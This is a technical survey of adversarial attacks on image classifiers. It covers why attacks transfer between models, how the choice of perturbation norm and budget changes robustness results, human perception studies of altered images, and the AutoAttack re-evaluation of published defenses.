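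Perturbation size may account for part of the difference. Each step is ε/T, so a pixel value changes by the full ε only if it moves in the same direction at every step. A value that moves up six times and down four ends at a fifth of ε. FGSM uses the full budget, and MI-FGSM uses more of it than BIM because its direction changes less between steps. Dong and colleagues mention the resulting larger L2 perturbations as another possible reason for the better transfer. Their tests with an L2 budget don't settle whether perturbation size matters, because the step there is also ε/T, so an attack that changes direction still leaves some of the budget unused.

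Momentum attacks worked even better when they used several networks together. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks and fooled the fourth, held-out network on 70% to 88% of images. Averaging logits always fooled the held-out network more often than averaging probabilities or losses. The team won both the targeted and untargeted attack tracks of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference.

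The same approach was weaker against networks defended by ensemble adversarial training, which adds examples built on other networks to the training data. It fooled a held-out defended network on 23% to 40% of images, even though two other defended networks were among the six surrogates. Targeted attacks fooled these networks less than 1% of the time, even with a budget of 48/255.

### Similar weights and aligned gradients

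Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer in 2014 as a consequence of linearity. If an attack succeeds by moving an image far enough in roughly the right direction, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and an example for one model has a good chance of lying in another model's region. They also proposed that networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier. Different samples of the training data lead to similar weights, because otherwise the classifier wouldn't work on new images. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates this with two logistic regression models that learned visibly similar weights from different MNIST images of 3s and 7s.

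Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network, which is much less linear. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network and the maxout network. The higher agreement with the softmax classifier supports the idea that maxout networks behave much like linear classifiers. Even 54.3% is high for a choice among nine wrong digits. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the RBF network was partly linear too. The agreement could also reflect the digits themselves, since a slightly altered 4 may look most like a 9 to almost any classifier.

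Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, made the role of similar gradients precise. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss, both at the original image. Under an L2 budget, the attacker takes a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient:

> δ = ε × ĝ ÷ length(ĝ).

If the target's loss is close to linear over this distance, it rises by the dot product of δ and g. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

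> rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × [length(ĝ) × length(g) × cosine] ÷ length(ĝ) = ε × length(g) × cosine.

The length of the surrogate's gradient has no effect, because the attacker uses only its direction. With a budget of ε = 0.5, a target gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.2 between the two gradients, the loss rises by 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. A white-box attacker steps along the target's own gradient, where the cosine is 1, and raises the loss by 1.0. To match this, the attacker with the surrogate would need a budget of 2.5, assuming the loss stayed linear that far.

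Under L∞, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so the increase in the target's loss depends on how many of those signs match the target's and how large the target's gradient entries are where they match. If the matching entries make up 60% of the target gradient's total absolute size and the signs differ on the other 40%, the loss rises by 60% − 40% = 20% of the white-box amount.

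The L2 formula also suggests why ensembles help. Suppose an attacker averages the gradients of four surrogates. All four gradients have the same length, and the cosine between any two of the five models, including the target, is 0.2. Averaging keeps what the gradients share and partly cancels the rest. The average therefore has a cosine of about 0.32 with the target's gradient, compared with 0.2 for a single surrogate, and the loss rises about 1.6 times as much.

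On ImageNet, the cosines between different networks' gradients are far smaller. Liu and colleagues measured averages between 0.01 and 0.04 for pairs of their five networks. They concluded that the gradients were almost perpendicular and that Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation didn't hold at this scale. But the networks' decision boundaries lined up well in the plane that Liu and colleagues plotted around one image.

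A small cosine may be enough for an attack to transfer when the perturbation is large. Two random directions among 150,528 image values typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in magnitude, with either sign equally likely, so an average of 0.02 is probably not chance. By the formula, a step with a root-mean-square size of 23 and a cosine of 0.02 has the same effect as a white-box step of size 0.46. DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet was 0.19% of the image's L2 size, which on the same scale is 0.48 for a pure white image and less for any other. The two sizes are close, so weak alignment could explain much of the transfer, but the comparison is rough because a network's loss isn't linear over such a large step.

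Demontis and colleagues identified three influences on transfer. Two come from the formula: how sensitive the target's loss is to small changes in the input, given by the length of its gradient, and how well the surrogate's and target's gradients align. The third is how much the surrogate's loss depends on the sample of training data. A complex surrogate's loss may have peaks that would move if the surrogate were trained on other images, and an attack that reaches one of these peaks may not raise the target's loss.

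They tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. For the digits, they trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images of 8s and 9s, with a simpler and a more complex version of each kind of model. In every kind of model they attacked white-box, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Across the experiments, surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced more transferable examples, and simpler models usually made better surrogates. Regularization, which keeps a model simple, therefore tends to make it harder to attack and more useful for attacking others.

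### Shared adversarial directions

The gradient is the direction that raises the loss fastest, but many other directions may raise it enough for an attack. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counted how many of these directions can be perpendicular to each other. Suppose a full step along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as the attacker needs. A step of the same length in a direction with a cosine of 0.2 to the gradient is then sufficient. At most 1/0.2² = 25 such directions can all be perpendicular to each other, and the paper gives a way to construct them.

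On two fully connected MNIST networks, with an L2 budget of 5, this method found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 25 also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to the full budget, fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. Two models' adversarial regions are more likely to overlap when each region covers more directions.

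Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, shared fewer directions. The method found 15 for the surrogate, and only two transferred to the target, although random combinations still fooled it 63% of the time. The perturbation budget was also large compared with the average L2 perturbation of 1.36 that C&W had needed to fool a different MNIST network when targeting the easiest wrong label.

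Tramèr and colleagues then measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries were. They moved each image toward an adversarial example, toward the nearest test image of another class, and toward a random point that the model assigned to another class. In all three cases, the boundaries of two models were usually closer to each other than to the original image. An image pushed somewhat past the surrogate's boundary will therefore often cross the target's too. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their perturbations.

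Adversarial training moved the decision boundary surprisingly little. Along the direction of an adversarial example, the undefended surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away from the input on average. The gap between that boundary and the target's was 0.32 for an undefended target and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. The researchers concluded that adversarial training had mainly damaged the gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 results hint at something similar. FGSM examples built on the original maxout network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by examples built with its own gradients.

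Transfer is likely when two models' decision boundaries are close together, but this doesn't explain why separately trained models have such similar boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues showed that vulnerable models don't always share their weaknesses. They trained two classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, one linear and one quadratic, which can also use products of two input values. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them.

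The researchers then altered two pixels in the center of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels identified the digit perfectly, but a linear classifier can't compute a product. The retrained quadratic classifier relied on the two pixels, and flipping their signs fooled it, while the linear classifier still relied on the shape of the digit. Both remained easy to attack, but examples built on one no longer fooled the other.

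### Features that predict the label but are easy to change

The altered digits suggest that transfer depends on which features the models learn from the data. Tramèr and colleagues found further evidence for this with an attack that uses no gradient or surrogate model. They subtracted the average image of a 3 from the average image of a 7 and moved each image along the difference, toward the wrong digit, by an L2 distance of 4. People could still read the digits easily, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

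Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that attacks carry over between models mainly because of the data. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), they see vulnerability as a property of the dataset and not necessarily of how people train models. A dataset contains patterns, which they called non-robust features, that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can change. Models with different architectures learn many of the same patterns because all of them help with the task, so an attack that changes such a pattern will fool every model that relies on it.

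In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019), Ilyas et al. perturbed training images so that a network assigned them to other classes, and relabeled each image with its new class. Nearly all the labels now looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images classified unmodified test images far better than chance. If the perturbations had only exploited defects of the first network, the second would have had little to learn from them, so they must have contained patterns that also help to identify real members of the new class.

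### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these explanations describe different parts of the same process. Non-robust features can explain why separately trained models respond to the same changes. The models' gradients then align at least slightly, and their decision boundaries lie close together. Momentum improves transfer by favoring directions that persist across steps, and ensembles improve it by favoring directions that persist across models.

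The main disagreement is over whether the cause lies in the models or the data. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed models that are too linear, which implies that a sufficiently nonlinear model would not be vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues' account implies that a nonlinear model would remain vulnerable as long as it learned the same fragile patterns. The experiment with the two altered pixels partly supports both views. Transfer stopped because the two classifiers relied on different features, but their features differed only because one classifier was limited to linear functions. Linearity can also determine how much damage an attack does once the data have determined which features are available.

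The size of a target's gradient and the distance to its decision boundary can also disagree as measures of sensitivity. In a network trained with defensive distillation, the loss gradient can round to zero while the decision boundaries stay close to the images. The formula would then predict no rise in the loss, even though examples built on another network may still cross those boundaries. Gradient length is therefore a poor guide to transfer for targets that mask their gradients, and Demontis and colleagues themselves warn against comparing it across different kinds of model.

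Similarity between two models can't fully explain transfer, because attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. With MI-FGSM, 48.8% of the examples built on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4, while 65.6% of those built on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3. The cosine similarity between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this gap. Demontis and colleagues' account allows for it, because one model may be more sensitive as a target or have a smoother loss as a surrogate.

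Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether similarity between networks predicts how well attacks transfer. They compared many convolutional networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks represent the same pairs of images as similar in their internal layers. A regression model predicted transfer success with over 90% accuracy for C&W and for the black-box attacks they tried. But the results varied between subsets of the data, and they say prediction may work only under certain conditions.

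The similarity scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, and almost all were close to the average of 0.45, so the study had few very similar or very different pairs to compare. CKA also measures how networks represent images, which may have little to do with how they respond to a perturbation. Liu and colleagues' earlier results had already suggested that similarity between networks does not reliably predict whether attacks transfer. Untargeted examples built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, slightly more often than those built on either of the other two ResNets.

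## What the choice of norm does to the results, 2018 to 2026

An attack finds different weaknesses in a model depending on the norm, so a model can look robust in one norm and fail almost completely in another.

### The best step under each norm

Suppose a model computes the linear score 2a − b + 3c from three input values. An attacker wants to raise the score as far as possible with a perturbation of size ε. For now, we ignore the limits on pixel values.

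Under L∞, FGSM gives the best step. The attacker raises a and c by ε and lowers b by ε, so the score rises by (2 + 1 + 3)ε = 6ε.

Under L1, the sizes of the changes to the three values can add up to at most ε. Each unit of change raises the score by 2 if the attacker applies it to a, by 1 if to b, and by 3 if to c. The attacker therefore changes only c, and the score rises by 3ε.

Under L2, the score rises most when the perturbation points in the same direction as the weight vector, because the cosine between them is then 1. The weight vector (2, −1, 3) has length √14, or about 3.74, so the score rises by about 3.74ε.

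| Norm | Change to a | Change to b | Change to c | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | +ε | −ε | +ε | 6ε |
| L2 | +0.53ε | −0.27ε | +0.80ε | 3.74ε |
| L1 | 0 | 0 | +ε | 3ε |

On a deep network, where the gradient takes the place of the weights, an L∞ perturbation looks like faint noise over the whole image. An L2 perturbation also changes nearly every value, but most of the change falls where the gradient is large. An L1 perturbation typically looks like scattered specks on an otherwise unchanged image.

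Changing one value per step makes L1 attacks slow. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) therefore introduced SLIDE, an L1 attack that changes a fixed share of the values at each step, choosing those with the largest gradients.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that pixel limits give a better reason to change several values at once. Suppose ε is 0.5 in the example and c is already at 0.8. The attacker can raise c by only 0.2 before it reaches full brightness, and should use the remaining 0.3 on a. At a common CIFAR-10 L1 budget of 12, the best single step on an image of random pixel values changes more than 24 values on average. Earlier L1 attacks enforced the budget first and the pixel limits afterward, which could leave part of the budget unused. Croce and Hein corrected this and let the attack adjust how many values it changes.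 With 100 steps, their attack reduced one L2-trained model's accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE.

L1 perturbations don't have to be specks, however. On ordinarily trained models, the specks come largely from how L1 attacks choose their steps. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget fixed and also capped the change to each value. They ran three attacks on six such models, and in all 18 cases a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success. Against one ImageNet network, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%, although the attack then had to change at least 1,275 values to use its full budget of 20. Clipping a finished perturbation gave success rates up to 88 percentage points lower than applying the cap during the attack, because the attack could not use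 the freed budget elsewhere. Adversarially trained models varied more in how much a cap helped them.

### The conventional budgets

Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation budget of 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2. *Auto-ART* traces the L∞ figure to the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. In 2021, Croce and Hein described both budgets as standard. For L1, they followed earlier work on training against several norms and used a budget of 12.

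The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses this budget for its ImageNet ranking, and Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) used that ranking to choose the classifier for *SCOOTER*, their study of what people notice in altered images. Transfer studies often allow 16/255. Kurakin and colleagues used this as the largest budget in their 2016 tests with printed photographs, and Dong and colleagues used it for their momentum attack. Transfer attacks need a larger budget because the surrogate model's gradient points only roughly in the right direction for attacking the target.

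The table shows what the three CIFAR-10 budgets allow.

| Budget | Largest change to one value | Change per value if spread evenly | Largest possible L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| L2, 0.5 | 127.5/255 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 |
| L1, 12 | 255/255 | 1/255 | 3.46 |

An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value 16 times as much as an L∞ budget of 8/255 does, but it doesn't allow a change of even 3/255 to every value. The largest perturbations within the L∞ budget have an L2 norm about three and a half times the L2 budget. Because each budget allows perturbations that the other doesn't, a model with 60% robust accuracy under the L2 budget and 50% under the L∞ budget isn't necessarily better protected against L2 attacks.

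Which budget is more dangerous depends on the model. Take two linear models for CIFAR-10 images whose weight vectors both have length 1. The first gives all 3,072 values equal weight, and the second gives equal weight to 12 values and ignores the rest. Again ignoring pixel limits, these are the largest changes in score an attacker can cause:

| Budget | Model using all 3,072 values | Model using 12 values |
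|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.11 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1, 12 | 0.22 | 3.46 |

The first model is 16 times as sensitive as the second under L∞, and the reverse is true under L1. An L2 test would show no difference between them.

The L2 size that an L∞ budget allows also grows with image size. A budget of 4/255 on ImageNet is half the CIFAR-10 budget per value, but an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values, so the perturbation can reach an L2 size of 6.1. At 16/255, the budget used in transfer studies, it can reach 24.3. Comparing a transfer success rate at 16/255 with a white-box rate at 4/255 therefore doesn't show how much the attacker loses by not having the weights.

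*Defense Against the Dark Arts* gives one reason why L∞ became the most common choice. A good norm should count two images as close only if they deserve the same label. In the overview's example, a 7 and a 9 from MNIST are 3.21 apart in L2, while changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 produces an L2 distance of 8.4 and leaves the digit readable. An L2 budget large enough to allow this noise would also let an attacker turn the 7 into the 9. In L∞, the noise has size 0.3 and the two digits are 0.996 apart, so a budget of 0.3 allows the noise but not the change of digit. The overview adds that L0 and L1 can do better than they do in this example.

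### Robustness that doesn't carry over

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used attacks in three norms to test the best-known robust model of the time, the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. They also tested their own design, ABS, which learns a separate generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. Some of the tested networks first round every pixel to black or white. The table gives each model's accuracy under all the attacks in each norm combined. All five models classified about 99% of the original images correctly.

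| Model | L∞, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| L∞ PGD training | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The PGD-trained network was the most robust of the five in L∞ and the least robust in L0. The median attack on it needed to change four pixels, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Rounding alone gave 64% accuracy in L∞, because MNIST pixels are almost all close to black or white and a change of 0.3 rarely pushes one past the midpoint. Rounding gave no protection in L2, where an attacker can change a few pixels by more than that.

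Small changes to the budget can also reverse a ranking. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the PGD-trained network beat ABS with rounding by 88% to 77%. But it had been trained for that budget, and its robustness fell sharply just above it. The median perturbation that fooled it was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for ABS with rounding, so ABS with rounding would have come out well ahead at a budget of 0.35.

Its weakness in L2 had gone unnoticed partly because gradient-based attacks missed it. The L2 version of BIM left accuracy at 88%, while an attack that uses only the network's predicted labels reduced it to 37%. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below about the training budget. Most MNIST pixels are blank, and an L∞ attacker can't raise a blank pixel enough to have an effect. An L2 attacker can, but the gradient for a blank pixel is zero,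 so it doesn't show that a larger change would work. Training against strong L∞ attacks had therefore produced gradient masking in other norms, even though the L∞ results were sound.

### Why one model struggles to resist every norm

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some data no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks. Each input in this data has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, and in the positive class each averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that checks whether the sum is positive is right about 98% of the time.

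An L∞ attacker who lowers every weak feature by 0.04 moves their average sum from 200 to −200, which ruins a classifier that relies on them. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can lower the sum by only 2. If a classifier relies on the strong feature instead, a change of 0.04 can't alter the sign of +1, but an L1 attacker can use the whole budget of 2 to turn +1 into −1. The proof shows that, averaged over these two attacks, no classifier does better than guessing. The researchers caution that such data are much simpler than real images, so the proof doesn't show that the same conflict is unavoidable in practice.

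Their CIFAR-10 experiments suggest a milder conflict. They trained the same wide network against L∞ attacks at 4/255, against L1 attacks at about 7.8, or against both. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network resists both attacks.

| Training | L∞ attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| Worse of the two attacks on each image | – | 61.1% |

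The L1-trained network had 66.2% accuracy against L1 attacks alone, so a network trained against both L1 and L∞ attacks could not have been expected to do better than that against both. Training on whichever attack was worse for each image came within about five percentage points of this limit. L1 training also gave considerable protection against L∞ attacks, while L∞ training gave little against L1 attacks.

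Changes that no norm captures well are even harder to defend against. When the attacker could either use the L∞ budget or rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, the L∞-trained network's accuracy fell to 8.7%. Training on both kinds of attack raised this to 65.7%, but an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with a smaller L∞ perturbation lowered it to 56.0%. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues for the same reason that testing a model on any single, easily defined kind of perturbation is probably not enough.

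Better L1 attacks made the gap between norms look wider. Croce and Hein built an L1 version of AutoAttack and ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a budget of 12. An L∞-trained model kept 4.9% accuracy, an L2-trained one 26.9%, and one trained with their own L1 attack 60.3%, although all three had classified between 87% and 92% of the original images correctly. Another model, with a published L1 robust accuracy of 59.6%, kept only 7.6%. How much robustness carries over also depends on the budget. At 8 instead of 12, the L∞-trained model kept 16.0%.

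*Auto-ART* ran a similar comparison in 2026 on ten CIFAR-10 models from the L∞ leaderboard. Averaged over several kinds of perturbation, robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower than in L∞ alone. In each model's worst norm, robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower than in L∞. The worst norm was L1 for every model the paper plots. The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points in the paper's results.

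This drop is much smaller than the one Croce and Hein measured, perhaps partly because of the attacks used. For L1, *Auto-ART* used EAD, an older attack, with budgets from 1 to 10. In Croce and Hein's tests at a budget of 12, EAD left the L∞-trained model with 12.5% accuracy, while the full set of attacks left it with 4.9%. The 23.5-point figure therefore depends on these attacks and budgets and isn't a general estimate of how much an L∞ score overstates robustness.

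*Auto-ART* also cites *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing. This is not very surprising, because an attacker who can change the input enough can make any model wrong every time. The finding still shows that an average over attacks is a poor guide to security, since a real attacker would choose the one that works.

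### Do norms measure what people notice?

Norms are only a proxy for human judgment of how similar two images look. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued that a small Lp distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike.

A change doesn't need a small norm to leave a picture looking the same, because a slight rotation or shift can alter almost every pixel value. In two CIFAR-10 examples, such a change fooled a network and had an L2 size of at least 15.8, more than 30 times the conventional limit. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that norms treat all pixels alike, although people attend more to some, such as those along edges.

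To show that a small norm isn't sufficient, Sharif and colleagues had 399 people, divided into groups, label original images, ordinary adversarial examples, or images altered within the same budget to mislead both people and networks. On MNIST, changing about 4% of the pixels, or roughly 31 of 784, reduced people's accuracy to 3%. The JSMA attack used to test defensive distillation could change up to 112 pixels. The researchers stress that published adversarial examples don't necessarily mislead people, since most attacks aren't designed to. Their result shows that the budgets allow images whose correct label has arguably changed, so a defense that keeps the original label for those images is learning the wrong answer.

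Robust accuracy overstates a model's security if the budget excludes harmless-looking changes, because a real attacker can still use them. If the budget includes changes that alter what the picture shows, robust accuracy is too low, because some of the attack's successes aren't errors by the model. Lowering the budget reduces the second problem but makes the first worse.

Defenders of norms mostly accept these points and reply, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2019, that a precise limit makes results comparable. Shirian and colleagues also give reproducible comparison as the convention's benefit, though they criticize L1 budgets for leaving open how the change is distributed. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* adds that norms are easy to program and to study mathematically. These are convincing reasons to use norms when comparing attacks or defenses, but a norm-based score still doesn't measure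 safety against attackers who ignore the norm.

A better measure of visibility would answer the objection without losing precision, but none is clearly good enough. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with the changes people could just notice, and none matched well. The closest was the 3-norm, which is calculated like L2 but with cubes and a cube root, and even that varied a lot. LPIPS, which compares how a neural network represents two images, did better in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). It correlated well with how easily people spotted perturbations from seven kinds of attack, including L∞ and L2. But a measure built on a neural network may itself be open to adversarial attack. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) set out to test this risk because researchers had given it little attention.

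### What viewers notice when there is no norm limit

Some attacks drop the norm limit and try to make changes that look natural, such as recoloring a wall. Fazlija and colleagues tested whether people notice these changes. They collected complete ratings from 346 people who had passed tests of color vision and of their ability to spot edited images. Each person rated 50 original ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

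Three of the six attacks change colors, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. The target was an adversarially trained network. The success rate is the share of 2,966 correctly classified images on which the attack fooled the network.

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Rating of altered images | Rating of originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Color | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
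| cAdv | Color | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Color | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

An attack counted as imperceptible only if its images' average rating was demonstrably within 0.2 points of the originals'. No attack met this standard. The smallest gap was 1.1 points, for AdvPP, which rarely fooled the network. Natural Color Fool nearly always fooled the network, but people found its changes the most obvious.

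The result for cAdv contradicts its designers' study. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), workers saw an original and an altered image together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the cAdv image 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. The results may differ because Fazlija and colleagues' participants had more time and had just practiced looking for edits, so they were probably more alert than someone casually looking at a picture. Fazlija and colleagues also suggest that the attacks had to make larger changes to fool their adversarially trained target than they would have needed for an ordinary network.

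The study didn't include any norm-bounded attacks, so it can't show whether those are harder to notice. It does show that without a norm, researchers have no easy way to check that an attack is subtle. Fazlija and colleagues compared people's ratings with 15 automatic measures that score an altered image against its original. Even the best measure rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, and its correlation was close to zero for three of the six attacks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, recognized about 90% of the color-based alterations but only 29% of those made by AdvPP.

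## A standard test for defended models, 2020 to 2026

By 2020, robust accuracies from different papers were hard to compare because most researchers tested their own defenses with PGD and chose the step size, loss and number of restarts themselves. A poor choice made the defense look stronger than it was. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They meant it as a minimum test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

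### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The first two attacks are versions of PGD. Standard PGD keeps the same step size throughout, and Croce and Hein found that its loss usually stopped rising after a few steps. Their automatic version, APGD, starts with large steps that explore the whole budget and shortens them when progress slows:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, and carry over part of the previous movement at each step, as momentum attacks do.
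2. At fixed checkpoints, count how many steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% did. Also halve it if the highest loss so far hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size stayed the same there.
4. After halving, go back to the best image found so far and continue from it.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With ε = 8/255, the first steps are 16/255, large enough to move a value across its whole allowed range. If progress is slow at every checkpoint, the step size falls to 1/255 after step 70.

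The two versions of APGD differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, which fails when very large logits make the probabilities round to 0 and 1. The other uses the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

> DLR loss = −(correct class's logit − highest other logit) ÷ (highest logit − third-highest logit).

The table compares three losses on a model with three classes. The attacker tries to raise each of them.

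| Logits, correct class first | Cross-entropy | Highest other logit − correct logit | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.50 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 0 after rounding | −200 | −0.50 |
| 4, 3.9, 1 | 0.67 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
| 3, 4, 1 (misclassified) | 1.35 | 1 | 0.33 |

Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio by the same amount, so the DLR loss and its gradient don't change. A model therefore can't weaken this attack by inflating its logits, which is how defensive distillation weakened earlier attacks. The ratio uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest in its place, the loss would be exactly −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero.

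AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, aiming at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. On models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form lowered robust accuracy more than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 cases. It lowered one CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy to 37.5%, while the untargeted form lowered it to 49.4%.

The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image and moves the image toward it. AutoAttack counts FAB as successful if the perturbation it finds is within the budget. FAB also targets nine classes in turn, because computing a gradient for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at every step would take too much time and memory.

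The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed on models that mask their gradients. It changes the pixel values in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the model's scores move toward an error. It makes up to 5,000 tries per image.

### Counting the worst case for each image

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the previous attacks failed on, so a model is counted as robust on an image only if every attack fails. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another fools it on images 4 to 7. Robust accuracy is 50% under the first attack and 60% under the second, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on images 1 to 7, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 30%. Reporting only the stronger attack's result, or the average of the two, would overstate the model's robust accuracy.

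The table shows the accuracy that each attack left on five CIFAR-10 models, at an L∞ budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defense | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
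| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian regularization | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

The cross-entropy attack barely affected the level-set model, whose logits are so large that almost every entry of the gradient is zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective against it. On the k-winners-take-all model, FAB never succeeded, while random search did better than any gradient-based attack.

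APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks. On every deterministic model Croce and Hein tested, it came within 12 percentage points of the best attack. The worst shortfall was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

The choice of loss also mattered more than the automatic step size. On 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, average accuracy was one or two points lower under APGD than under the best fixed-step PGD with the same loss. Switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by 5.5 points, from 54.0% to 48.5%.

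### The re-evaluation of published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defense papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the model's designers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes much more computation. Some papers had tested only a subset of the images, so small differences don't necessarily mean that an attack was weak.

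The larger drops changed which defenses looked promising. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, adversarial interpolation training had the highest reported robust accuracy, at 68.7%. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.5%, below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network from 2017. The model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack used PGD-style training with extra unlabeled images, and its accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 59.5%.

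The PGD-trained network itself held up well. AutoAttack's result was less than two points below that of Mądry and colleagues' own strongest attack.

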